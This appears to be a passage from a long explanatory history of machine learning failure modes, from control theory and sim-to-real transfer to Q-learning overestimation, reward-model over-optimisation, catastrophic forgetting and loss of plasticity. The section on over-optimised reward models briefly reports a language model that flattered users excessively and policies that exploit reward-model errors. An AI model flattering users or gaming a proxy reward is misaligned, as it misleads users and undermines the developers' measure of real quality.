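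The note reaches level 5 because it derives the failure and states the conditions that produce it. As a remedy, it suggests designing the filter as if the plant had extra noise. Control engineers did not neglect the note. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) cite Doyle and warn students that such a controller may work very well at the assumed gain but be unstable at 0.9 or 1.1 times that gain.

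An agent trained by reinforcement learning in a single simulator can fail for the same reason as Doyle's controller, although Doyle's algebra applies only to linear systems. Training optimizes the agent for one model, and nothing in the objective rewards it for coping with a slightly different system. Benjamin Recht and his colleagues at Berkeley, who work on both control and machine learning, have cited Doyle's note in their research on learned controllers.

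### Fast dynamics left out of the model

One way to handle a wrong model is to use an adaptive controller, which changes its own gains while it runs and is therefore a learning system. In the common version, the designer specifies a reference model of how the plant should respond, and the controller adjusts its gains to make the plant's output match that model's.

Several groups proved in the late 1970s that adaptive controllers of this kind were stable. Their proofs assumed that the designer knew the controlled system's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between input and output. But every physical system has fast effects that its equations omit, such as the flexing of a shaft. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues examined how these effects influence a wide class of adaptive controllers in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*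 (1982). They published a corrected account the next year, after two other researchers found errors in their simulations.

The example in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983) is a plant that turns a command u into an output y:

y = [2 / (s + 1)] × [229 / (s² + 30s + 229)] u.

Here s stands for the time derivative. The designer knows about the first fraction, which responds over about one second. The designer's model omits the second, which has effects that fade with a time constant of about a fifteenth of a second and doesn't change a steady output. The controller computes its command as u = kᵣr + kᵧy, where r is the target, starting with kᵣ = 1.14 and kᵧ = −0.65.

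In the designer's model, which consists only of the first fraction, making kᵧ more negative is always safe because the output settles faster. With the fast part included, a standard stability test shows that the system becomes unstable when kᵧ falls below about −17.

The adaptation rule can push kᵧ that far by itself. It changes each gain at a rate proportional to the output error times the signal that the gain acts on. If a disturbance adds a small oscillation to the measured output, the oscillation appears in both the error and the signal. If the error contains a sin ωt and the signal contains c sin ωt, the product of these terms is ac sin² ωt, which is never negative and averages ac/2. The gain therefore drifts in one direction for as long as the disturbance lasts.

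Rohrs and colleagues simulated several cases:

| Target r | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output appears to settle while kᵧ drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | Output settles for a long time, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's response lags by exactly half a cycle, so each correction arrives with its sign reversed and reinforces the error. The last two cases are more worrying because anyone watching the output would have thought the controller was working. Only the gain showed that it was going to fail. A weaker disturbance delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so halving that disturbance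 makes the failure take four times as long.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. In the 1985 journal version, they made an exception for cases where a backup controller known to be stable could take over. The Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström, commenting in the same issue, disagreed about the cause. He argued that a constant target reveals only one fact about the plant, but the controller was adjusting two gains, so the gains could drift along a line of combinations that fitted the data equally well. He proposed using a target signal with more variation at low frequencies, or switching adaptation off when the signal was uninformative.

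The work is at level 5, and control engineers built on it. Some limited how far the gains could move, and others stopped adaptation when the error was small. In 2011, *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, still described robustness to unmodelled dynamics as a long-standing problem and offered a solution for linear plants whose full state can be measured.

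Deep learning researchers met the first half of this failure, fast dynamics left out of the model as in Rohrs's plant, in robots. In 2018 Jie Tan and colleagues at Google trained a four-legged robot in simulation to run, and traced much of its trouble in reality to the simulator's omission of the motors' behaviour and the delay between sensing and acting. The second half, the drifting gain, could not occur in Tan's robot because its controller's weights were fixed before it left the simulator. It would matter for a system that keeps learning while in use.

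### Controllers that depend on their simulator

A learning algorithm can select policies that benefit from errors in its model, which Doyle's controller did not do. A policy's score in a simulator is its real performance plus the simulator's error. Suppose one way of walking scores 10 both in reality and in the simulator, while another scores 4 in reality but gains 8 points from a fault in the simulated friction. The search chooses the second because its simulated score is 12. Trying more policies also makes the search more likely to find a large error, as happened with Sims's swimming creatures.

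Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, warned in 1992 that software which controlled a simulated robot well was almost certain to fail completely once somebody moved it to a physical one. His main reason was that sensors return fuzzy and sometimes wholly wrong readings. But he reported no experiment to support the warning, so it stays near the bottom of the scale.

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), quoted Brooks's claim and tested it. They built a careful simulation of the Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across, from measurements of its motors and sensors. They then evolved small neural networks in the simulation to avoid obstacles or approach a lamp. For each task, they ran the evolution five times with no noise in the simulation, five times with the noise measured on the real robot and five times with twice that amount. When they loaded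 the networks into the robot, its behaviour always bore some resemblance to the simulation, contrary to what Brooks had expected. The match depended on the amount of noise in the simulation and was very good when that amount was realistic. They admitted that the Khepera was probably far easier to simulate than most robots.

Two years later, *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) explained why noise helps. Any simulation models some features of the world and fills the remaining gaps with arbitrary values. A controller that relies on the arbitrary values will probably fail in reality. Jakobi proposed varying those values randomly between trials, so that no controller could score reliably by using them. The modelled features also had to vary enough to make the controller tolerate inaccuracies in them. He hypothesised that a simulation built this way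 could be as crude as one liked.

His evidence was that controllers evolved in very simple simulations worked on two real robots. One was a Khepera with a simple memory task, and the other was a robot suspended from a gantry that had to tell a triangle from a square under very noisy conditions and steer towards the triangle. The method was also much faster than evolving controllers on physical robots. An earlier group had needed 65 hours to evolve collision avoidance on a physical Khepera.

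Random variation in a simulator helps only if it resembles the errors that matter. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that some groups of sensors err together, whereas simulations usually gave each sensor independent noise. Adding shared noise to the simulation improved transfer to the real robot.

In other work, the robot learned its model from data. Schneider (1996), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, observed that the simplest method treats the learned model as correct, and proposed using the model's uncertainty to avoid catastrophic failures during learning. Atkeson and Schaal (1997), in *Robot learning from demonstration*, had a robot arm swing up a pendulum by planning with a learned model. They found that adding a second kind of learning, which did not use the model, helped compensate for errors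 that more data would not remove.

Jakobi's analysis is a level 5 anticipation of domain randomisation, now a standard way to train robots in simulation. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a deep network to locate objects using simulated images with random colours, lighting and camera positions, and it worked on real photographs. They use the term "reality gap", which appears in the 1995 title, in the first sentence of their abstract. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube in simulations whose physical properties varied over increasingly wide ranges. The real hand succeeded in 60% of attempts at scrambles needing 15 turns and 20% of attempts at those needing 26. The mechanism and the remedy are the same as Jakobi's, and Doyle's fictitious noise is similar in spirit.

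The closest modern match for the 1995 experiment is one from 2018, in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned world model of a video game. A world model is a network that predicts what the agent will see next, so it can serve as the agent's simulator. In some early versions, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. When the model's predictions had very little randomness, the agent scored 2,086 in the model but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play. With more randomness, it scored 918 in the model and 1,092 in the real game, but increasing the randomness further lowered the real score.

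World models have improved a great deal since then. In September 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented Dreamer 4, which learned Minecraft from recordings and practised only inside its own world model. It then found diamonds in the real game, a task that takes thousands of steps, though in under 1% of attempts. Training in a learned model can evidently work despite exploitable errors, but accuracy over long sequences remains hard to achieve.

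### The largest of several noisy estimates

Choosing a policy by its simulated score means taking the largest of many uncertain numbers. The same step occurs inside Q-learning, a method of reinforcement learning that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. When an action brings a reward r and leads to state s′, the agent moves its estimate towards

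r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is the discount factor. With few enough states, the agent can store each value separately and the estimates become correct. In larger problems a neural network has to estimate them, and its estimates contain errors.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that these errors do harm even when they average zero. Suppose that n actions are equally good, and that each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −ε and ε. Mark the n errors on a line of length 2ε. They cut it into n + 1 pieces, each 2ε/(n + 1) long on average. The largest error is one piece below the top of the line, so on average it equals

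ε − 2ε/(n + 1) = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

The average overestimate is a third of ε for two actions, two thirds of ε for five and about 0.82ε for ten. Each action's estimate is right on average, but the maximum is too high because it tends to select an action whose value was overestimated. The bias disappears if one action is so much better than the rest that no error could change which looks best. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where several moves are often about equally good, than in games with few good moves.

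Each update passes the bias back to earlier states. Suppose reaching a goal earns a reward of 1, and let c be the bias. A state one step from the goal should have a value of γ, but the agent computes γ(1 + c). If that exceeds 1, the agent values this state more than reaching the goal. With five actions and ε = 0.1, c is 1/15, so γ must not exceed 15/16, or about 0.94, to avoid this.

Lowering the discount factor γ shrinks the true values far from the goal until neighbouring states differ by less than the overestimation bias. In the worst case that Thrun and Schwartz analysed, with five actions and an error of 0.1, no γ works for paths of eight steps or more. A path of 60 steps would require errors below about 0.0094, less than 1% of the reward.

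They tested the theory on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Their best learner failed completely when the discount factor γ was 0.98 or more. One of the less successful networks often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no correct value could exceed 1. They suggested several remedies, such as adding artificial training examples with low values to make the network pessimistic where it had little data.

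This is a level 5 result, and later researchers built directly on it. *Double Q-learning* (2010), by Hado van Hasselt, describes a method that keeps two sets of value estimates, each learned from different experience. One set chooses the action and the other supplies its value. If a chance error makes an action look best in the first set, the second set is not especially likely to overestimate it too, so the upward bias disappears. The method can underestimate values instead, because the chosen action may not be the best one.

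By then, people who trained large networks had still given the problem little attention. DeepMind's first Atari-playing agent, in 2013, used ordinary Q-learning. In 2015 van Hasselt and two colleagues at DeepMind showed that its successor overestimated values in practice, and they cited Thrun and Schwartz's earlier explanation. Using the double method raised the agent's median score across 49 games from 94% to 115% of a human tester's. In 2020 Aviral Kumar and colleagues also revived the pessimistic remedy, training agents from fixed records and deliberately lowering the values of actions that the records did not contain.

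### Over-optimised reward models

Developers of language models often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They use its scores to improve the language model. The simplest way is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

If all the answers are equally good, Thrun and Schwartz's formula gives the amount by which the winning score is too high. The overestimate is then harmless, since any answer would do. It becomes harmful when a large error makes a poor answer score higher than a good one. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the same effect in business decisions, called it the optimizer's curse, and recommended shrinking each estimate towards the value expected beforehand.

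Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured the effect in 2022. Human judgments are expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller ones on its preferences. As they optimised against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the large model's score followed the curve

d(α − βd),

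where α and β depend on the reward model, and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and by twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Specifically, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 0.8 for 4 answers and 2.4 for 1,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

Best-of-n sampling, like Q-learning, favours overestimates, but the reward model stays fixed during sampling, so its errors don't feed into later estimates and grow. Reward models can also make errors far larger than ±ε. In 2024 Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved that if extreme errors are common enough, optimisation can raise the score without limit and bring no real improvement, even with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Gao and colleagues explained their result by Goodhart's law, which doesn't predict the size of the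 effect.

The remedies resemble those in value learning. Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that using the lowest score from several reward models practically eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. In 2025 Lorenz Wolf and colleagues repeatedly retrained the reward model on the language model's newest answers and found that over-optimisation decreased with each round, but the gains also shrank. The problem also reached the public that year. In April OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively, and said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

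### Value estimates that diverge

In 1995, Leemon Baird showed that estimated values can grow without limit. In his example, several states all lead to the same state and every reward is zero, so the correct values are all zero. A linear function can represent these values exactly. Yet temporal-difference learning, a standard method that moves each state's estimated value towards that of the next state, drives the function's weights to infinity.

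In a smaller example, a single weight w gives the first state a value of w and the second a value of 2w. The first state leads to the second, with no reward. Each update to the first state's value changes w by α(2γw − w), where α is the learning rate. When γ is close to 1, any increase in w raises the target, 2γw, nearly twice as much as the estimate, w, so the error grows. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies w by 1.098, and after 100 updates a weight of 1 has grown to more than 11,000.

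If the second state leads to the end of the task, again with no reward, and the agent updates it as often as the first, its value of 2w is too high, and correcting it multiplies w by 0.6. The two updates together multiply w by about 0.66, so w shrinks to zero, its correct value. Divergence therefore requires the agent to train on states in different proportions from those in which it would visit them. This happens in off-policy learning, where the agent learns about one way of behaving from data produced by another.

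Baird also proposed a remedy, in which the gradient accounts for how the target depends on the weights. In the example, this multiplies w by about 0.90 at each update. His paper reaches level 5 because it gives both a mechanism and a remedy. Its successor, *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* (1998), tabulated which algorithms had known counterexamples and noted that some could fail even with infinite training time.

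Other papers examined which algorithms can diverge. Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000) proved that two popular algorithms could oscillate but never diverge. One of them had trained TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that played at the level of leading human players. Fairbank and Alonso's *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation* constructed examples in which values diverge even though the agent always follows its current best policy. Yao's *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (2023) credits gradient temporal-difference methods with curing the divergence, and notes that researchers still use Baird's example to compare off-policy algorithms.

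DeepMind's 2013 Atari paper cited Baird's work on this failure in warning that off-policy learning could make a Q-network diverge. The agent worked even though it combined all three ingredients of what Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto later called the "deadly triad": a function approximator, targets built from its own estimates, and off-policy data. In 2018 van Hasselt and colleagues trained many variants of such agents and found that their value estimates often rose above anything the rewards could justify but rarely diverged. Computing the targets with an older copy of the network or using double Q-learning made these overestimates less common. Some reinforcement learning methods that developers now use for language models avoid the problem because they score complete answers and don't learn from their own value estimates.

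## Forgetting and loss of plasticity in cognitive science models

A neural network trained on something new can lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network can also lose plasticity, meaning that after long training it becomes worse at learning anything new, even if its old knowledge is intact. Psychologists described both failures before deep learning. They used networks to model human memory, so they cared whether the networks learned and forgot as people do. Machine learning researchers remembered the work on forgetting but largely overlooked the work on plasticity.

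### One set of sums after another

In 1959 the psychologists Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood asked people to learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then to learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The participants' memory of the first pairs faded gradually as they practised the second.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen ran a similar test on a network in 1989, using arithmetic. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research, describes the experiment. McCloskey and Cohen trained the network by backpropagation on 17 sums that include a 1, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it got them all right, and then only on the 17 sums that include a 2. Within five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After five more it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was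 zero. A further experiment, closer to the one with syllables and adjectives, showed the same abrupt loss.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found similar forgetting in networks that learn to reproduce whatever pattern they receive. A pattern counts as recognised if the network's output closely matches it. Ratcliff trained the networks on items one after another, as people study them in memory experiments, and tried several network types and pattern sizes. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. More training could also make them worse at telling studied items from unfamiliar ones, whereas people usually improve with study. Noel and Amanda Sharkey explained in 1995 how this can happen. A network that learns to copy enough patterns can eventually copy any pattern, so unfamiliar patterns also count as recognised.

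McCloskey and Cohen wrote that researchers already knew new learning disturbs old learning, but sometimes described the effect as mild or easy to avoid, which might be why it had received so little attention. They contributed measurements of how bad the effect could get.

### Why shared weights lose old knowledge

A network of this kind stores everything in the same weights. Suppose it has three inputs and one output, and should output 1 for pattern A (1, 1, 0) and −1 for pattern B (0, 1, 1). Its output is the sum of the weights on the active inputs. Training it on A with the delta rule, starting from weights of zero, gives weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0). Training it next on B alone lowers each of the last two weights by 0.75, which gives (0.5, −0.25, −0.75). The output for B is now correct, but the output for A has dropped from 1 to 0.25 because both patterns use the middle weight.

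The network can store both patterns, since weights of (1, 0, −1) produce the correct output for each. It loses A only because training on B doesn't penalise errors on A. If the experimenter keeps switching between the two patterns, each switch halves the remaining error, and the weights approach (1, 0, −1).

Giving each pattern its own weights would prevent the interference, but French stresses that networks need shared weights to generalise from one pattern to another. He adds that in networks with hidden layers, a small change to the weights may badly damage what the network has learned. His evidence is a 1990 experiment in which tiny changes to a network's starting weights greatly altered how long it took to learn. This supports his claim only indirectly, because the experiment measured learning time rather than forgetting.

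A network that gives wrong answers on old items may still retain some knowledge of them. In 1989 Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg measured how quickly a network could relearn the old items, a test Hermann Ebbinghaus had used on human memory in the nineteenth century. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything often relearned it very fast, although later work found cases where the loss was more severe.

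Animals may also forget in this way. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. The second switch took them as long as the first, which suggests that little remained of the original learning. Rats that had first learned both delays together could switch back rapidly.

### Remedies of the 1990s

Most early remedies were designed to reduce the overlap between patterns. French's 1991 method slightly strengthened the most active hidden units for each pattern and weakened the rest, so that each pattern relied on only a few units. This greatly reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many patterns to learn. But networks that rely on few units for each pattern tend to be worse at generalising and at telling patterns apart.

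Hetherington took another approach, described in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, the summary of a 1993 workshop. He first trained the network on many items of the same type as those it would later learn one after another. With Ken McRae, he found that this eliminated interference if the items had enough structure in common. The network had already learned the regularities, so learning a new item changed it little. Language model developers also train on a huge and varied body of text before teaching a model anything specific, though for other reasons.

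The most direct remedy for forgetting is rehearsal, which mixes some of the old items into the new training. It works well but requires keeping the old data. In 1995 Anthony Robins introduced pseudo-rehearsal, which does not. He fed random patterns into the trained network, recorded its responses, and mixed these input-response pairs with the new items. Together, the pairs approximated what the network had already learned. The method reduced forgetting substantially, though less than rehearsing the real items.

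This work as a whole is at level 5 because it includes demonstrations, an explanation and several remedies with known limits. It wasn't neglected, since psychologists cited it heavily and James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind cited it in 2017 when they proposed protecting the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Their proposal became one of the best-known methods in deep learning.

### From random patterns to the model's own text

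Random patterns are a weakness of pseudo-rehearsal, as they were in the training of Vasconcelos's digit readers, because almost none resemble the inputs the network will receive. French asked in 1999 whether better artificial patterns were possible. In 2017 Hanul Shin and colleagues provided them for deep networks by training a second network to generate images like the old ones, a method called generative replay. They discussed pseudo-rehearsal by name, so they were developing Robins's idea, not rediscovering it.

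A language model needs no second network, because it can write its own examples. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, use text that the model produces without a prompt. The three methods follow the same steps:

| Step | Pseudo-rehearsal (Robins) | Generative replay (Shin and colleagues) | Self-generated replay (Marek and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a record of the old learning | The trained network | The trained classifier and an image generator | A frozen copy of the language model |
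| Produce inputs | Random patterns | Generated images | Text the model writes unprompted |
| Produce the answers to preserve | The network's responses | The old classifier's labels | The frozen copy's probabilities for each next word |
| Retrain | On new and artificial items together | On new and generated images together, for both networks | On new text, with a penalty for changed predictions on the old |

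In one test, Marek and colleagues trained a small language model on four tasks in turn: adding, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. When it also trained on examples of the old tasks it had generated itself, it forgot nothing.

They also taught a version of Meta's Llama with about a billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Meta has not published the original training data, so they had the model generate replacement text, prompted only with the marker that opens a text. Penalising changes in its predictions on this text almost eliminated the drop in its scores on tests of science and general knowledge. Training it instead to predict text from another developer's public collection made forgetting worse than using no replay, possibly because the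 model had to learn that text too. Robins had avoided this problem because he also trained his networks to preserve their existing responses.

The older idea of mixing in real data is also still used. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models to follow instructions in 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues added text from the original training to reduce performance losses on other tasks. But some of the history has been forgotten. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) names Shin and colleagues among its predecessors and presents synthesising replay data directly from the model being trained as its innovation, although Robins's networks had done this thirty years earlier.

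### Forgetting in large language models

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a narrower set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and learns from their scores.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models by each method on tasks in mathematics, science and tool use. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning lost much less of their earlier ability. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model, which they measured with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

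They looked for the reason in a small network trained to label pictures of digits and clothing. They trained it further on digits alone, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one. Reinforcement learning let the network keep the acceptable answers it already tended to give, whereas supervised training made it adopt an arbitrary set, and it forgot more about clothing. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting here, compared with 71% in the language models. When they chose supervised labels as close as possible to the network's existing answers, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore comes from the answers the model trains on, and supervised training can achieve it too.

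Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models. Reinforcement learning preserved old abilities because the models learned from their own current answers, not because of the penalty that developers often add for moving away from the original model. Pseudo-rehearsal also trains a network on its own responses to keep it near its old behaviour, but those responses are to random inputs instead of new tasks. However, according to *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits of a 3-billion-parameter model but taught it a science task more slowly.

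Experiments designed to study forgetting may exaggerate how much of it occurs in practice. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 widely used models with the versions they came from. They checked individual questions, because an average score can stay the same when a model loses one fact and gains another, and they corrected for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with larger losses on questions about culture. Supervised and reinforcement learning had similar effects. This need not contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, because they compared the two methods on identical tasks, while developers choose data and settings to keep a model generally useful.

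Choosing a suitable learning rate can remove much of the difference. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning with the right settings could achieve similar gains on new tasks with little or no forgetting, but that too high a learning rate caused catastrophic losses. A model with 14 billion parameters behaved the same way, so its size did not solve the problem.

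Harmon and colleagues found that larger models generally forgot less, but *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting across most abilities. Marek and colleagues offer a possible explanation, that spare capacity matters more than size itself. They trained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, mostly filling its capacity. It could then improve its Spanish only by losing English, even with replay. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English. A large model trained on an enormous amount of text may thus have less spare capacity than its size suggests.

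The 1989 relearning test has a modern counterpart. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that never used some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules, but their internal representations of the rules lasted much longer. A language model that no longer shows an ability may therefore still have most of what the ability requires. This matters for safety training, which can suppress a dangerous ability without removing it.

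Some forgetting has a more specific cause, which the psychologists' networks could not have shown because they had no large vocabulary. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) located much of it in the output weights for tokens absent from the new data. Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient plus a small constant, so even a tiny gradient can move a weight a long way. Raising that constant for the output layer alone removed 39.4% to 67.9% of forgetting in seven stable test settings, with models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Combining this change with replay worked even better. Restoring the affected weights after training recovered less than 5%.

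### Words learned late

People are faster to recognise and say words they learned early in life than words they learned later, even when both are equally common. Psychologists call this the age-of-acquisition effect. Several doubted that a neural network could show it, because catastrophic forgetting should leave the network best at whatever it learned last.

Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000), in *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*, found that a network shows the age of acquisition effect if training on the early words continues. They trained networks by backpropagation on one set of patterns, then added a second set while still training on the first. People learn vocabulary similarly, since they go on using "dog" after they learn "mortgage". The networks performed worse on the late patterns than on the early ones, and were worse at telling the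 late patterns apart.

Ellis and Lambon Ralph examined the hidden units and traced the cause to a gradual loss of plasticity. Early training pushes the units' outputs towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid curve is almost flat and little of the error gets through, as in Hochreiter's analysis of vanishing gradients. At an output of 0.99, the same error changes the weights feeding the unit about 1/25 as much as at 0.5. The network therefore adjusts less easily to words introduced late. Ellis and Lambon Ralph also studied the effects of vocabulary size, learning rate, the sparseness of the patterns, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step.

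In the same year, Smith, Cottrell and Anderson brought the topic to NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with *The Early Word Catches the Weights*. They trained a network with 20 inputs, 15 hidden units and 20 outputs to reproduce 200 random patterns, all available from the start. They found that "the patterns that get to the weights first, win". The later the network learned a pattern, the higher its final error on that pattern tended to be, with a correlation of 0.749.

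This is weaker evidence for loss of plasticity, because some patterns may be harder, so that the network learns them late and never learns them well. Smith and colleagues found that the network tended to learn patterns earlier if they resembled the rest of the training set. Ellis and Lambon Ralph avoided most of this difficulty by choosing which patterns the network met late. Their study has a tested mechanism and is at least level 4. Psychologists continued the work. For instance, Monaghan and Ellis (2010) reproduced the effect in a model of learning to read and again attributed it to changing plasticity.

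### Loss of plasticity in deep networks

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested the problem on a much larger scale. They trained a network to distinguish one pair of ImageNet's 1,000 classes after another, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so any decline in accuracy meant the network was learning less well. An earlier version, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a network without hidden layers.

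In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot received rewards for walking forwards. Its performance improved for about 3 million time steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed every time, though its surroundings had not changed. Many units in the networks had become dormant, meaning they almost never produced an output, and the weights had grown steadily. Adam and some other popular techniques made the problem worse.

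Weight decay helped preserve plasticity in many cases. The best remedy was continual backpropagation, which replaces the least useful units with new random ones. It measures a unit's usefulness by its average output and the size of its outgoing weights. A new unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disrupt what the network has already learned, and the method protects it from replacement until it has had time to learn. In a layer with 512 units, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

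Dohare and colleagues' explanation is close to the one Ellis and Lambon Ralph gave in 2000. A sigmoid unit stuck near 0 or 1 and a dormant unit in a modern network both pass back almost no error. However, Ellis and Lambon Ralph compared early and late items in one growing vocabulary, whereas Dohare and colleagues mostly measured how well a network learned a new task after thousands of others. The simulations from 2000 gave no sign that a network could become worse than one without hidden layers, or that a walking robot could stop walking. The explanation is also incomplete. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues find that the loss surface becomes nearly flat in most directions before a network fails, so gradient descent has few directions in which it can reduce the loss.

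The 2024 paper cites Ellis and Lambon Ralph, and says that the psychology literature first showed loss of plasticity at the turn of the century. Its list of earlier work includes psychology papers from 2000 to 2004 and machine learning papers from 2018 onwards, but nothing from the years between. Between those periods, machine learning researchers hardly cited the psychology simulations, despite the paper at NIPS. Even after the 2024 paper appeared, J. Fernando Hernandez-Garcia, one of its authors, told the University of Alberta (2024) that the team was the first to demonstrate the phenomenon. He may have meant in current systems. A 2026 paper with him as first author credits both studies from 2000.

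In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. All the models eventually learned it less efficiently, including some trained on a constant mixture of languages instead. The smallest declined from the first cycle, but a model with 83 million parameters improved or held steady until the seventh.

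Larger models thus keep their plasticity for more tokens, but the increase is less than proportional to their size. The smallest model began to decline after about 8,000 tokens per parameter, and the 83-million-parameter model after about 3,400. Marek and colleagues report that developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, so loss of plasticity could already affect them, though nobody has measured it in such models. Starting again from random weights restores plasticity, but *FIRE* (2026) found that this works poorly for language models, because the reset model lost so much of what it had learned that it could not outperform the original, even after the original had become worse at learning.

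## Warnings that proved wrong, and the early papers on double descent

The psychologists who simulated forgetting and loss of plasticity were right about deep networks. Several more famous warnings from the same period were wrong or overstated, and any hit rate has to include them. Most of them rested on a sound proof or experiment that was wrongly extended to larger networks.

### Local minima

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss, so it can stop at a local minimum, where every small change raises the loss even though much better weights exist elsewhere. Even tiny networks can have such minima. In 1989 Eduardo Sontag and Héctor Sussmann constructed 125 training examples on which the squared error of a single sigmoid unit, with four weights and a threshold, has a local minimum that is not global. In 1995 Peter Auer, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth proved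 that the number of local minima for a single unit can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton recalled in a 2015 review that in the late 1990s, when most of the field had given up on neural networks, many researchers believed a network of thousands of units would be hopeless. They added that poor local minima are rarely a problem in large networks.

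The 1986 backpropagation paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had already explained why extra connections help networks avoid poor local minima. The three had found such minima only in networks with just enough connections for the task. Adding a few more gave the weights extra directions in which to move around the barriers, because a point that is lowest in two directions may still have a way down in a third.

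*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) describes the same contrast between small and large networks. Networks too small to fit their data were highly sensitive to their starting weights, so the researchers started each one from the trained weights of a smaller network. Large networks reached almost zero training loss from random weights. The warning about local minima was therefore reasonable for the networks of 1989, and it proved wrong later because networks became larger.

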